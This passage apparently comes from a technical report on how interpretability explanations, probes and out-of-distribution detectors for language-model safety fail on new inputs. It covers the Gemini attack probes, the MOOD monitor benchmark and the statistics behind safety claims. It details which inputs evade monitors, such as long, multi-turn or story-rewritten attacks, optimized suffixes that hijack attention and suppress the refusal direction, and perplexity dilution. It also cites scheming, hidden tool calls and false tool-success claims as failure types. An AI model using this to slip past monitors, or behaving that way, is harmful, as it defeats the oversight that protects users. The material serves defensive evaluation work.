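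This was typical of the 25 neurons they examined. Annotators found a shared pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets, and random directions in activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a neuron or direction for anything.

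Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one neighbourhood and resemble each other. The researchers distinguish global concepts, which become more common along a direction in every region, from dataset-level concepts, which do so only in one dataset's region. They advise testing every explanation on several datasets.

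Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly to get features with a single meaning, but these features have similar problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a feature automatically named "mentions of living rooms". They measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random sentence with the phrase above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French, and the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Another feature picked out Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, although it was automatically named "names of researchers and scientific authors".

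The same researchers compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes trained directly on activations. In eight tests with shifted inputs, such as translated sentences or altered names, the ordinary probes generally did better.

Ordinary probes don't transfer reliably either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that show whether a question is answerable from the information given. On the passages used for the search, the best features were about 80% accurate and an ordinary probe about 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both also did well on equations with a missing variable. But the features did badly on yes/no questions, and the probe on questions about whether the model knew a celebrity's age.

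Heindrich and colleagues then searched the other datasets directly and found good features for several of them. The autoencoder had learned these features, but a search on one dataset had picked different ones. Combining more features improved accuracy on the original passages but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. This suggests that researchers should search for a feature on several kinds of text at once rather than add more features from the same search.

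The autoencoder's training text matters too. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested autoencoders on a small chat model. One trained on web text could not express the model's internal signal for refusal as a short list of understandable features, while one trained on chat data did better. The web-text autoencoder had either missed the relevant concepts or scattered them across many features, so a developer who relied on it might have concluded that the model had no clear refusal signal.

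### Typos, synonyms and searched tokens

Much smaller changes to the text can also alter the features. Suresh and colleagues trained a small model and its autoencoders on simple stories without typos, then tested them on stories with typos. With one typo in every word, nearly 30% more features became active than on clean text. The researchers call the additional features spurious, which is plausible here because neither the model nor the autoencoders were trained on typos. They found a similar increase in Llama 3.1 8B, but its training data surely included many typos, so some of the additional features may represent them correctly.

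The researchers also compared jailbreak prompts that worked on Llama with ones that failed. Of the 100 features most correlated with success, successful prompts activated 10.2 on average and failed ones 5.3. Part of this gap comes from choosing the features for their correlation with success. Successful prompts also activated more features overall, which is better evidence that they put the model in an unfamiliar state.

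*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) compares the most active features before and after a single token is changed. The table gives rough results for several open models.

| Change to one token | Overlap with the original features | Effect on individual features chosen for testing |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary synonym | 66% to 73% | None switched on or off |
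| A token found by search | 20% to 30% | Search could switch off about 90% of active ones |

The synonym row is more relevant to everyday use. An ordinary rewording changed roughly 30% of the list of active features, so a monitor that compares whole lists would report large differences between inputs with the same meaning. A monitor that tracks a few strongly active features would have been affected by the search but not by the synonyms.

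To test whether the model had lost the meaning, Li and colleagues trained ordinary probes to detect each dataset's topic, such as whether a prompt was harmful. After the changes found by the search, the probes missed at most 4.5 percentage points more cases than before. The information was still in the activations, but the autoencoder's description of them had changed. This doesn't show that ordinary probes are robust, because the search targeted the autoencoder's features, and a search against the probes might have made them fail too. Most of the prompts were also under 30 tokens, so one token was a sizeable part of the input.

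### The refusal direction

The best-known explanation of a safety behaviour is more specific than a feature name. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and subtracted the averages:

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

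This gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position they examined. They used further prompts to choose the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal. Removing this direction from the activations made the models answer many harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. These interventions show that the direction has a causal role in refusal, which a correlation alone could not have shown.

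The harmful instructions came from benchmarks such as AdvBench and HarmBench. Golchin and Wetter found that these benchmarks depend heavily on words that openly signal bad intent, so the direction might partly reflect such words. A developer can check this by measuring the direction on harmful requests that don't contain them.

Arditi and colleagues also tested the direction on unreadable text in one small model, Qwen 1.8B. For 128 harmful instructions, they measured how closely the activation at the last token before the reply aligned with the direction. The alignment was high for the plain instructions and stayed high when they appended random text. With an optimized suffix of the same length, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. A test with only random gibberish would thus have made the signal look reliable, much as it did for the reward models that were later fooled by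 gibberish found through search.

The researchers traced the change to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction. When the optimized suffix was present, they drew mainly on it, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. This part of the study covered only one model and one suffix.

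Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, examined many more suffixes, mainly on Gemma2-2B. They concentrated on the fixed tokens that chat software inserts between the user's message and the model's reply. To measure how much a group of tokens T influences the last of these, they used a dominance score:

dominance of T = (contribution of T · total) / ‖total‖²

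The total is everything that attention adds to the last token in one layer, the contribution of T is the part that comes from T, and the dot is the dot product of the two vectors. The scores of all tokens add up to 1. Optimized suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the harmful instruction's influence faded starting in the early layers.

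In 1,000 cases where a suffix had made the model comply, Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the suffix to those final tokens. The model then refused almost every time, whereas blocking other paths had this effect only occasionally. This is strong evidence that the flow causes the failure in the model they tested. The lower scores of handwritten jailbreaks suggest that a monitor based on this pattern would miss some of them.

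The suffix results are consistent with the claim that the refusal direction controls whether the model refuses, since refusal disappeared when the signal fell. But the optimized suffix also showed that harmful requests do not reliably activate the direction in Qwen 1.8B. A developer who uses the direction as a harm detector needs harmful requests to activate it reliably.

The model may still represent the harm separately. Arditi and colleagues mention earlier research in which suffixes barely changed a separate direction for harmfulness. If both results hold in the same model, a probe for harmfulness could still work on inputs that suppress the refusal signal. The two studies used different methods, so a developer would have to check this on the model in question.

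### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Probes matter in practice because they are cheap enough to run on every message. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes made about as many errors overall as a prompted language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in its products.

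The researchers trained most of the probes on short requests and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input. Some were long inputs of up to about a million tokens, with the harmful request before, after or among large amounts of code. In other tests, the researchers applied known jailbreaks to short requests or had a language model rewrite each request as a story. The table shows the share of attacks that each classifier missed, and the last row shows false alarms.

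| Test inputs | Linear probe | Attention probe | Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | Selected new probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
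| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on ordinary long inputs | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed on long inputs for a simple reason. It gives each token a score and averages the scores over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) × Σ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activation for token j and w is the probe's learned weights. Suppose that 50 harmful tokens score +10 each and every other token scores −1. In a message of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5, which the probe would flag. In a message of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for an input with no harmful tokens.

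The attention probe averages over tokens using learned weights, but in a million-token input the other tokens still outweighed the request. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and returns the highest result, so a single short passage determines its score. It missed only 3.0% of long attacks, although it wasn't trained on any. Adding long inputs to the attention probe's training data also worked, but training then took 22 times the resources.

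Taking the maximum of the token scores gives a long input more chances to cause a false alarm. Another design, which used the highest-scoring token for each part of the probe, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long inputs. A miss rate on a new kind of input therefore means little without the false alarm rate on harmless inputs of the same kind.

The new architecture evidently helped with inputs of a million tokens of code, but it helped much less with the other shifts. The selected probe missed 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. It missed 42.5% of the stories, almost as many as the older attention probe. The stories were fluent paragraphs, each written by a model in one attempt without feedback.

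*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) offers a possible explanation for failures like this. The researchers withheld certain combinations of features from training and found that linear probes and sparse autoencoders failed on them. A simple boundary can separate a concept in the combinations used for training but fail on new ones. A probe trained on harmful requests and harmless stories, but no harmful stories, could fail in the same way. If so, a developer should add missing combinations of features to the training data, as well as any missing individual features.

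How much these failures matter depends on the deployment distribution. If 10% of attacks are in long inputs and the rest are in short ones, the linear probe misses 22% of attacks overall and the selected probe misses 8%. An evaluation with only short attacks would have measured miss rates of 14% and 9%, and the choice between the probes would have looked much less important.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

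Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model. The system treats an input as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is above an upper one. It sends anything in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a decision.

The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone while passing on about 8% of cases. One version beat the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The error measure counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, to suit a product in which attacks are rare. This is why the selected probe could have an overall error of 2.6% and still miss two fifths of the stories.

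A combination like this helps only when the probe is unsure, because a new kind of input that the probe confidently misclassifies never reaches the language model. The linear probe's score of −0.999 in the example above would be read as confidently "harmless". A developer should therefore measure how many missed attacks fall between the thresholds for each kind of input, and send the kinds on which the probe is known to fail straight to the language model. The language model can also miss attacks, as it did with 20.7% of the stories.

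### Finding out what went wrong

When an explanation fails on new inputs, the right fix depends on whether the explanation was wrong from the start, was correct but incomplete, or failed because the model used a different mechanism on those inputs.

An explanation of a feature can be wrong because it names something that merely accompanied the real cause. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82. The feature responded mainly to punctuation, and it separated the two because the AI-written samples more often ended in a full stop. To test for this, an evaluator would collect AI-written and human-written passages, each with and without a final full stop, and compare the feature's response across the four groups. If the feature follows the full stop regardless of who wrote the text, the evaluator should discard the explanation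 that it detects AI writing.

The "living room" feature was right but incomplete. To detect this, an evaluator keeps the meaning fixed, varies the language, format or length, and measures how often the feature responds to each version. If it doesn't respond to a version, the evaluator trains a fresh probe on that version. If the fresh probe finds the concept, the model represents it and the explanation needs extending. If not, the model may not have extracted the input's meaning, or the probe may be too simple. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports, based on tests on images, that a feature can detect an unfamiliar concept accurately and still cover only part of it. It adds that not responding to unrelated inputs is a separate property, so a low false alarm rate doesn't show that a feature is complete.

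If the model uses another route, the explanation holds for the inputs researchers studied, but the model produces the same behaviour differently on other inputs. An evaluator can test for this by disabling the component on both kinds of input. Suppose removing the refusal direction cuts refusals of typed requests from 95% to 5%, but refusals of harmful instructions in tool output only from 95% to 80%. Something else must produce most of the refusals in tool output. As a control, the evaluator should also remove a random direction of the same size, since any damage can change a model's behaviour.

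Finding different activations on the two kinds of input is a reason to run this test, but it can't replace the test, as the weak evidence for a separate gibberish pathway showed.

Such interventions can mislead, as Makelov and colleagues explain, because a model may have backup components that become active only after researchers disable the usual one. If the behaviour survives, the evaluator should check whether the disabled component was active on those inputs beforehand and whether others took over only afterwards. If both are true, the original explanation may correctly describe how the model normally works.

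An intervention can also succeed by waking a pathway that the model wasn't using. Copying an activation along a direction v from prompt A to prompt B gives:

new activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B) × v

Here p_A and p_B are the strengths of the two activations along v, which has length 1. Suppose v is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions. The activation along the first is +2 for A and −2 for B, but this direction has no effect on the output. The second direction could change the output, but the activation along it is zero for both prompts. The difference p_A − p_B is then 4/√2, so the copy raises the activation along the second direction from 0 to 2. The output changes as if v carried the concept, although the model never used v to tell the prompts apart.

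*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several different refusal-related directions, yet pushing the activations along any of them increased refusals in much the same way. Increasing refusals by pushing along a direction therefore doesn't show that the model itself relies on that direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend further evidence, such as tracing which components write the signal and which read it. They also found that copying activations in the main stream between layers was less prone to the illusion than copying them inside a layer.

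### Stating where a finding holds

An explanation that fails in some cases can still be useful. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the strongly active features were robust to every synonym substitution. An autoencoder trained on chat text described refusal in a chat model better than one trained on web text. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes worked very well on public datasets whose training and test inputs came from the same source. Google could reasonably deploy a probe that misses some attacks, because the probe is one of several safeguards.

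This defence works only if the developer states the range. For a feature or circuit, that means specifying which text researchers found it on, which other kinds of text they tested it on, which layer it is in, and whether a second training run reproduced it. For a probe, it means giving miss and false alarm rates for each kind of input, as in the table for the Gemini probes. None of those rates estimates how well a probe handles instructions hidden in a tool's output or another agent's message, so an agent's developer would have to measure that separately.

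A stated range also has to be enforceable. If a monitor is valid only for short chat messages, the software can check an input's length and source before trusting the result. Unusual content is harder to recognise, although Suresh and colleagues suggest that activations far from those in the training data could serve as a warning. Inputs outside the range should go to a different safeguard, because a "harmless" verdict from a probe that has never been trained or tested on such inputs is not evidence that they are safe.

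## Flagging inputs that fall outside what was tested

An out-of-distribution detector can catch unusual content from a familiar source, which checks on an input's length and source miss. It scores how much each input differs from a reference sample and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The developer can limit the safety claim to unflagged inputs and handle the flagged ones differently.

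Engineers of self-driving cars and other autonomous systems already limit safety claims in this way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains that such a claim holds only within the system's operational design domain, a written description of the conditions it should handle. If a detector signals that the system has left this domain, the system can alert an operator or switch to a safer mode with reduced performance.

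Their example is a system built to read European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign is inside but barely present in the training images. The system may also have failed to learn a sign that does appear in those images. A detector that compares inputs with the training images could well flag the Chinese sign, but it is unlikely to flag the sign the system failed to learn, because that sign resembles the training images. Finding failures on familiar inputs still requires ordinary testing.

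### Perplexity and dilution

The simplest detector uses perplexity. For a text of n tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

The detector calculates perplexity by averaging the logarithms of a language model's token probabilities, reversing the sign and undoing the logarithm. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, the same as if there were ten equally likely tokens at each step.

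Because perplexity is an average, ordinary text can hide a short strange passage. Suppose a message has 200 tokens, of which 190 have a probability of 0.1 and ten have a probability of 0.0001. In base-10 logarithms, the ordinary tokens contribute 1 each and the strange ones 4 each:

perplexity = 10^((190 × 1 + 10 × 4) / 200) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

Ordinary messages would have a perplexity of about 10, and many harmless ones would reach 14. Ten strange tokens would raise the perplexity of a 2,000-token message only to 10.4, but if the detector calculated perplexity over just those ten tokens, it would get 10,000.

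*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) was an early test of both methods on prompts with optimized suffixes. Each method flagged all of those prompts but none of the plain requests in AdvBench. A perplexity filter can therefore work as intended and still accept hundreds of dangerous requests in ordinary English.

Checking a message in windows also creates more opportunities for false alarms. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) uses windows of eight tokens and a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary windows pass. A 1,000-token message contains 125 non-overlapping windows. If false alarms were independent, about 12% of harmless messages of that length would trigger at least one, as would 71% of harmless 10,000-token messages. Developers therefore need to measure the false alarm rate per message,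 at realistic lengths.

Some harmless text naturally has high perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. An agent's tool output is full of such text.

### Mahalanobis distance

The other common detector looks at a model's activations instead of its predictions. It has four steps.

1. Run a large sample of familiar texts through a model and record one list of activations for each text, such as those at the last token.
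2. Calculate the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.
3. For a new text with activations z, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance, (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).
4. Flag the text if the distance is above the threshold.

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations where familiar texts hardly vary. Suppose there are only two activations, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A text 5 units from the average on the first activation alone has a distance of 5, while a text 5 units from the average on the second alone has a distance of 0.5.

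The familiar sample should come from the inputs tested to support the safety claim. If a developer tested a model on Q but fits the detector to the model's much broader training data, the detector may accept inputs that the tests didn't cover.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested how well perplexity and Mahalanobis distance distinguish BBC articles from CNN and Daily Mail articles, using a model trained to summarize BBC articles. The perplexity of the model's summaries gave an AUC of 0.424, worse than guessing, because summaries of the unfamiliar articles tended to have lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles. The Mahalanobis distance of the same summaries gave 0.944. In a separate translation test, neither method could recognize legal text as unfamiliar, possibly because it shared many words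 with the training data.

*Rainproof* (2022) points out that the Mahalanobis distance assumes familiar texts form a single cluster. If they form two clusters, at −10 and +10, the average is 0, and a text at 0 looks perfectly familiar although it resembles neither group. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) partly avoids this problem by calculating separate averages for safe and unsafe training inputs and using the distance to the nearer one.

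Many versions average the activations over all tokens, which reintroduces dilution. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. The familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while the unfamiliar texts have tokens near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so the detector can't separate them. The paper's method learns which tokens to weight. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, it wrongly accepted 4.7% of unfamiliar inputs in a summarization test, compared with 39.7% for the averaged Mahalanobis distance, but it accepted 70% of unfamiliar inputs in translation.

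### The MOOD benchmark

These experiments measure whether a detector recognises unfamiliar text, but a safety claim depends on whether the detector helps catch unsafe behaviour. To test this, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, 2026). They combined detectors with guard models, classifiers that flag unsafe prompts or answers.

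Existing guard models were trained on large safety datasets, so researchers struggle to find failures that are new to them. Once researchers publish one, developers are likely to train the next guard model on it. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 labelled conversations that left out seven known types of failure, then tested the models on those types. The underlying language models' original training data may have described such failures, but the researchers argue that this matters little because a guard model learns what counts as unsafe mainly from its later training.

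The guard model and detectors scored whole conversations, including the assistant's answer. The researchers combined the scores as follows:

combined score = guard score + λ × detector score

They used only familiar data to choose λ, taking the largest value that did not reduce detection of familiar failures. They then set the threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations caused a false alarm. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model.

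| Type of failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Pretending that a tool exists or worked | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding a tool call from the user | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming (planning harm while avoiding detection) | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
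| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Steering users towards harmful acts | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar types | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% with both detectors, but those averages include the familiar failures. For the unfamiliar types only, adding the detectors raised the average from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the monitor still missed about three in five unsafe conversations.

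The failures with tools are the most worrying for anyone deploying an agent. In one test conversation, a tool returns an error and the assistant says it has created the user's playlist. Every tool call in the training data had succeeded and was labeled "safe", so the guard apparently learned that tool calls are safe. Perplexity didn't help because only a few tokens in such a conversation are unusual.

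Training on a related failure helped much more. When the researchers added conversations with hidden tool calls to the training data, the guard's detection of false claims about tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. But a guard trained on all six of the other types caught only 1.9% of the insecure code. Developers should train on the failures they can foresee, but this experiment suggests that guards will still miss nearly all cases of some others.

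The benefit of adding detectors also varied between models. With familiar failures included in the average, adding both detectors raised it by 7.5 points for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but by only 0.4 for Gemma 2 27B. The researchers suspect they trained Gemma 2 27B with unsuitable settings. Tightening the false alarm limit to 0.5% cut the gain for Gemma 2 9B from 7 points to 1.8.

### False alarms on unusual harmless text

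The 1% false alarm rate applies only to familiar conversations. Feng and colleagues tested unfamiliar but harmless ones by machine-translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. Adding the perplexity detector raised the false alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis detector raised it to 98.4%.

The Mahalanobis detector correctly identified the Swahili conversations as unlike its reference sample, but they weren't unsafe. Suppose a service receives a million harmless messages a day, 2% of them in Swahili. The detector would flag about 19,700 Swahili messages and 9,800 others. Two thirds of the false alarms would come from the 2% of messages in Swahili, and Swahili speakers could hardly use the service.

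Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference sample cut its false alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6%, and it caught as many unsafe conversations as before. This fix takes little data when the developer knows which language to add, but Swahili speakers would still face over seven times the usual rate of false alarms. The developer would also have to repeat it for other languages, file formats and specialist subjects.

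Once this repair makes the detector accept Swahili, the guard has to recognise unsafe Swahili by itself, and MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations to test whether it can. The guard made no mistakes on the harmless ones, but that could be because it understands Swahili or because it rarely flags anything in that language. Before teaching a detector to accept a new kind of input, a developer should test the model and its guard on unsafe examples of that kind. Otherwise the safety claim will cover inputs for which there is no evidence.

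In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) take the more optimistic view that unfamiliarity alone is a good sign of harm. They fitted a detector called T3 to about 40,000 safe prompts and treated anything untypical as a threat. T3 could catch 95% of the harmful examples in OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, while flagging 2.0% of safe prompts. The best rival flagged 51.7%. In one test, T3 also separated harmful text in 14 languages from safe prompts with an AUC of about 0.95 or higher.

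However, the safe prompts in these comparisons came from general collections of requests to assistants, which Ganguly and colleagues describe as English. A detector could score well by separating tweets from requests, or French from English, without recognising harm. A fair comparison would use harmless tweets and harmless French, and MOOD's Swahili result suggests that these could cause many false alarms. T3 also did much worse on XSTest, a benchmark where the harmful prompts look more like ordinary ones, with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.68.

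### Unsafe text that looks familiar

Failing to flag an input unlike those tested is more dangerous than flagging a familiar one, because an accepted input receives no extra scrutiny. Fluent machine-generated text is especially likely to cause this error. A language model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its text often has low perplexity under another language model. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), model-written documents designed to spoil a system's answers had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for genuine financial texts, so a filter for high perplexity would have flagged the genuine texts first.

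Activations may not separate machine-written text from human-written text either, particularly if the reference sample already contains model-written answers, as MOOD's does. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Human Texts Are Outliers* that machine-written texts cluster tightly, with an average distance of 0.30 between two of them, compared with 0.47 between two human texts. A new machine-written document could therefore land close to those already in the sample. Human and machine texts were much farther apart, at 1.60, so a detector fitted only to human text might flag machine text. But the researchers used a network trained to group similar texts, and the activations that a safety detector uses may not separate the two so clearly.

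A detector can also miss unfamiliar inputs because its model never learned the features that distinguish them from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance would flag dogs as unfamiliar. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The training task didn't require features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the classifier gave them similar activations. Language models learn far more varied features, but a guard model trained only to separate safe from unsafe chats could have the same problem with tool output.

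*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that no detector can be perfect when the distributions it must separate overlap. Tested and untested inputs overlap if the same text can come from both kinds of source. For example, a user might type a list of file names, or a tool might return the same list. A detector that sees only the text must accept both or flag both.

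A detector also needs to be tested on inputs that a search has selected to look familiar, because its miss rate on ordinary unfamiliar text doesn't show how often it would miss these inputs.

### What the limited claim says

With a detector, the claim about private files becomes "the model reveals a private file on at most a stated share of the inputs that the detector accepts." A full statement also gives the detector's reference sample and threshold, the share of traffic it flags, and what happens to flagged inputs.

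The share of flagged traffic matters because a detector that flags everything makes the safety claim true but useless. Theoretical work therefore limits both the errors on accepted inputs and the rejections of familiar ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) proves that such a guarantee is possible for certain yes/no classifiers, even if an adversary chooses the test inputs. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) summarizes the result as an error rate that shrinks roughly with √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d measures how complex the classifier can be. For large neural networks, d is too big for the formula to give a useful limit, so a developer has to rely on measured rates.

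Let q be the upper bound on the model's failure rate for tested kinds of input, and u the share of deployment inputs from untested sources. The detector misses a share m of those untested inputs. If it flags a share s of all traffic, and the fallback for flagged inputs fails at a rate of at most g, then:

failure rate on P ≤ (1 − u) × q + u × m + s × g

As before, the formula assumes that the model fails on every untested input it answers. In the earlier example of 520 clean prompts, q is 0.57% and u is 5%. Suppose first that the fallback never fails.

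| Detector's miss rate on untested inputs | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100%, or no detector | 5.55% |
| 99.3%, as for false claims about tools in MOOD | 5.51% |
| 60.8%, the average for MOOD's seven unfamiliar types | 3.59% |
| 10% | 1.05% |
| 1% | 0.60% |

These figures are shares of all inputs. For a claim about accepted inputs only, the developer divides by the share the detector accepts. With a 10% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate on tested kinds of input, the detector accepts 94.55% of traffic, so the bound becomes 1.05% / 0.9455, or about 1.1%. False alarms therefore barely change the bound, but they reduce how much traffic the claim covers.

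The fallback has to act before the model's answer can do harm. If the software only records flagged inputs for later review, the model still answers them, and the bound returns to 5.55%. If the software sends them to a weaker model or a human reviewer instead, the benefit depends on how often that fallback succeeds. In the same example, the detector flags 5.45% of traffic, so a fallback that fails 10% of the time adds about 0.55 percentage points to the bound.

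The detector's miss rate also needs evidence. If the detector flags all of 300 independent samples from an untested source, its miss rate on that source is below about 1% with 95% confidence. But a developer with 300 samples can also run the model on them, which gives direct evidence of how the model fails. The detector is most useful for sources nobody thought to sample, and its miss rate on those is unknown.

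Existing guarantees don't remove this difficulty. *SIFT* (2026) gives a method for choosing a threshold t so that, with enough samples:

chance of an error, given a score of at least t ≤ α

Here a high score means the system is confident enough to accept an input, and α is the highest error rate the developer will tolerate. The guarantee requires calibration samples drawn independently from the same source as later inputs. When the source changes, the scores can also become less reliable. In tests on images, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that as the inputs shifted further, classifiers became worse at setting aside the cases they would get wrong. Applying a miss rate measured on one source to a new source is therefore another linking assumption.

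A developer can make that assumption less arbitrary by copying MOOD's design. The developer leaves one known source out of the detector's reference sample, measures how often the detector misses it, and repeats this for each source. If the results vary as much as MOOD's, from about 10% to over 99%, the average is a poor guide to the next unknown source. A cautious developer would use the worst result, even if the detector then contributes almost nothing to the bound.

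The detector can still help estimate u, the untested share, which the bound otherwise takes as known. If it flags a share f of familiar inputs, then:

u = (s − f) / (1 − m − f)

Suppose the detector flags 1% of familiar inputs but 3% of all traffic. If it catches 40% of unfamiliar inputs, about 5% of the traffic is unfamiliar. If it catches only 10%, about 22% is. A rise in flags is therefore a reason to sample and read the new inputs, but a steady rate is only weak evidence that nothing has changed, because the rate would hardly move if the detector missed nearly all inputs from a new source.

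## Building and reporting an evaluation that covers the missing inputs

An evaluator can't know a detector's miss rate on a new source of inputs without sampling that source. To make a claim about everything a system receives, an evaluator has to collect inputs from each source, search for failures that random samples are unlikely to contain, and combine the results. The example here is an assistant that holds users' private files and takes input from people and programs.

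### Listing what can write to the system

The evaluator starts by listing the parts of the model's context and recording who or what can change each one. For an office assistant, the list might include the user's typed messages, uploaded files, incoming email, web pages, tool results, error messages, other agents' messages, the model's own notes from earlier sessions, and the developer's instructions. Outsiders can write the emails and web pages, so either could contain an optimized input.

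The most likely mistake is leaving a writer off the list. To check, the evaluator can take a hundred complete contexts from the logs and try to trace every passage to a listed writer. Any passage that can't be traced comes from a writer the list is missing. The evaluator can't rely on the logs' labels alone, because a message labelled as the user's may come from another model, as in many of the coding sessions Mason analysed.

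### Dividing the inputs by source

Each input should belong to exactly one group. An agent's context mixes text from several writers, so the simplest method is to treat each run of the model as one input and classify it by what triggered it, such as a user's message or a tool result. Runs whose context contains a string that someone found by search go into a separate group for optimized inputs, whatever triggered them.

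A group that is too broad can hide a weakness. Suppose the assistant fails on 2 of 1,000 agent inputs, and both failures are among the 100 inputs that contain web pages. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.63% for the whole group but 6.2% for web pages alone. If the assistant later browses more, the figure for the whole group will be too low. Failures that cluster in one tool or file type suggest that the group is too broad. The evaluator should then draw a fresh sample from that subgroup, because choosing a subgroup after seeing the failures tends to exaggerate its failure rate.

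### Sampling each source separately

If 10% of a service's inputs come from tools, a random sample of 1,000 inputs contains only about 100 tool inputs. The evaluator should choose a sample size for each source, draw that many inputs at random from recent logs, and account for each source's share later.

For x failures in n independent tests, the usual exact upper bound u, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the solution of:

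Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) × u^k × (1 − u)^(n − k) = 0.05

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of n. The left-hand side is the chance of x or fewer failures if the true rate is u. With no failures, it reduces to (1 − u)^n, the rule used earlier for 520 clean prompts. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which puts 0.025 on the right-hand side for a 95% interval. For 3,000 tests without a failure, this raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.12%, so a report should state which version it uses.

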